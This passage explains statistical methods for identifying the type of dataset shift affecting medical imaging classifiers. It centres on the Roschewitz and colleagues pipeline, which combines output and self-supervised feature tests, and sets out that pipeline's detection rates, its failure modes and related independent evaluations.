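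Removing images of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect. With 1,000 images, tests on the classifier's output probabilities detected it in 40% of cases and tests on autoencoder features in 30%, compared with 90% and 70% for medium-strength rotations and similar changes. But removing one of ten classes entirely is a label shift of only 0.11 nats, and in some of the tests only a tenth of the class was missing. These results therefore do not show that output tests are generally better at detecting input changes than label shift.

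A test on a classifier's outputs cannot by itself show which kind of shift occurred, because a change in either the class shares or the images can alter the outputs. One of the tests also found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

### The pipeline of Roschewitz and colleagues

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) combine tests on outputs with tests on image features to identify the kind of shift. The features come from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels. Because these features aren't learned for a particular task, they are more likely to capture differences between scanners that a pneumonia classifier may learn to ignore.

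The pipeline has five steps:

1. Compare the source and target outputs with one KS test per class, and compare the features with an MMD test. If no test is significant after adjusting for their number, report no shift.
2. Estimate the target's class shares from the classifier's probabilities, using a later version of the class-matching method of Wen and colleagues.
3. Resample the source images so that their classes have the estimated shares.
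4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, report prevalence shift.
5. If the features still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift only.

Step 4 is in effect the mixture test, because it asks whether the old classes in new proportions can explain the new images.

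Roschewitz and colleagues tested the pipeline on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created prevalence shifts by resampling the classes, and covariate shifts by changing the share of women, the mix of scanners or the mix of image collections. Each result comes from 200 random target samples.

The two kinds of test detected different shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues give these detection rates for 1,000 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays:

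| Shift | Outputs | Self-supervised features |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Scanner | 75% | 100% |

A detection rate of 5% is no better than chance, because the tests should raise a false alarm in about 5% of samples with no shift. The two tests together detected nearly all the shifts in the table. With 250 mammogram exams of four images each, the output test detected only 25% of scanner shifts. All the feature tests detected at least 80%, except the one that used a network with random weights.

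Detection also depended on the choice of features. With 250 images, self-supervised features detected 85% of changes in the share of women on average. In one set of chest X-rays, features from networks trained with labels missed a fall in that share from 44% to 25%, even in large samples. Self-supervised training on ImageNet photographs worked about as well as training on medical images, and sometimes better, so a hospital may not need to train its own network.

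### How often the diagnosis is right

With 1,000 target images, the pipeline correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts on average. With 500, it identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of scanner shifts. The average for mixed shifts hides large differences:

| Mixed shift | Correct with 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Share of women and prevalence, RSNA chest X-rays | 97% |
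| Share of women and prevalence, PadChest | 75% |
| Scanner and prevalence, PadChest | 77% |
| Scanner and prevalence, mammograms | 79% |
| Image collection and prevalence, retinal photographs | 100% |

Natural shifts often change both class shares and images, so the lower figures matter most in practice. A pipeline with 75% accuracy misdiagnoses one mixed shift in four. The 200 samples for each setting come from the same pool of images, so the rates do not show how much performance would vary between hospitals.

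These results are consistent with the identification limit. In the invented lung X-ray example, resampling the source to 20% pneumonia would make it match the target exactly, so the pipeline would report prevalence shift even if the true cause were covariate shift. The pipeline succeeded in the experiments because changes in scanners or patients altered the features in ways that new class proportions could not reproduce.

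The last step is especially prone to error. A new scanner can make a classifier more likely to report disease, which may inflate the pipeline's estimate of prevalence. If resampling to that wrong estimate makes the outputs match while the features still differ, the pipeline reports a mixed shift although prevalence has not changed. If both the scanner and the prevalence have changed, the scanner's effect on the outputs may remain after resampling, and the pipeline then reports only covariate shift.

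As with DetectShift, a small sample can also hide a real difference, and at step 4 this would lead to a false report of prevalence shift.

### A mistake in the written definition

The June 2025 revision of the paper by Roschewitz and colleagues defines label shift with p(y|x) fixed instead of p(x|y), as does the closing summary by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Roschewitz and colleagues call their definition a typo in a reply to reviewers, and the conference version uses the standard one. Their experiments are unaffected because resampling images by class keeps p(x|y) fixed.

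The shifts in these experiments are covariate shifts only in the loose sense, so the results show how well the pipeline separates label shift from visible changes in the images. They provide little evidence about strict covariate shift, which is harder to distinguish from label shift when an evaluator can observe only p(x).

### The wrong remedy after a wrong diagnosis

Roschewitz and colleagues argue that identifying the type of shift matters because each remedy suits only some shifts. Correcting for a label shift that has not happened can damage calibration, and software that makes images from different scanners look alike cannot correct a change in prevalence. But they did not test any remedies, as one of the reviewers pointed out.

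In the X-ray example, the Bayes correction changes the answer for hazy X-rays from pneumonia to healthy. This raises accuracy from 74% to 84% if the cause is label shift, but lowers it from 81% to 77% if the cause is strict covariate shift. With these numbers, an evaluator who cares only about accuracy should apply the correction if they think label shift is at least 31% likely. That threshold would change if missing a case of pneumonia were worse than a false alarm.

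Both kinds of correction have done damage in experiments. The label-shift correction did so in the intrusion study, and recomputing batch-normalisation averages did so when Gong and colleagues grouped images by class.

### Independent tests

No other group appears to have published a test of the full pipeline by December 2026. The closest work is *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether tests on features and outputs respond to changes that matter. It uses two public chest X-ray classifiers and 30 image changes, including noise, blur, rotation and altered brightness.

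A classifier's last layer turns internal features into the scores that determine its answer, but moving the features in some directions doesn't change the scores. Badea and colleagues also shifted the features along one of those directions, which left every score the same apart from rounding error. The feature test detected all six such shifts, and the output test detected none.

For the 30 image changes, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. The average change in predicted probabilities was the best predictor of how much the Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities, would worsen. The feature measures predicted this no better than guessing the average worsening. But a feature measure was the best predictor of how much two other scores would worsen, so the output test is not always the better guide to harm.

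These results support the pipeline's use of both kinds of test, but they also mean that the pipeline could report a covariate shift that does not affect the classifier. They do not show whether it can distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift, because none of the 30 changes altered the class proportions. The features also came from the classifiers themselves rather than from a self-supervised network, and neither classifier met the accuracy standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance.

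Earlier evidence on feature tests is less favourable. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a benchmark on retinal images, found MMD tests less accurate than output tests and domain classifiers. The paper recommends trying detection methods on shifts that a deployed system has already encountered. Data from those shifts could also test the pipeline's diagnoses wherever the true labels have since arrived.
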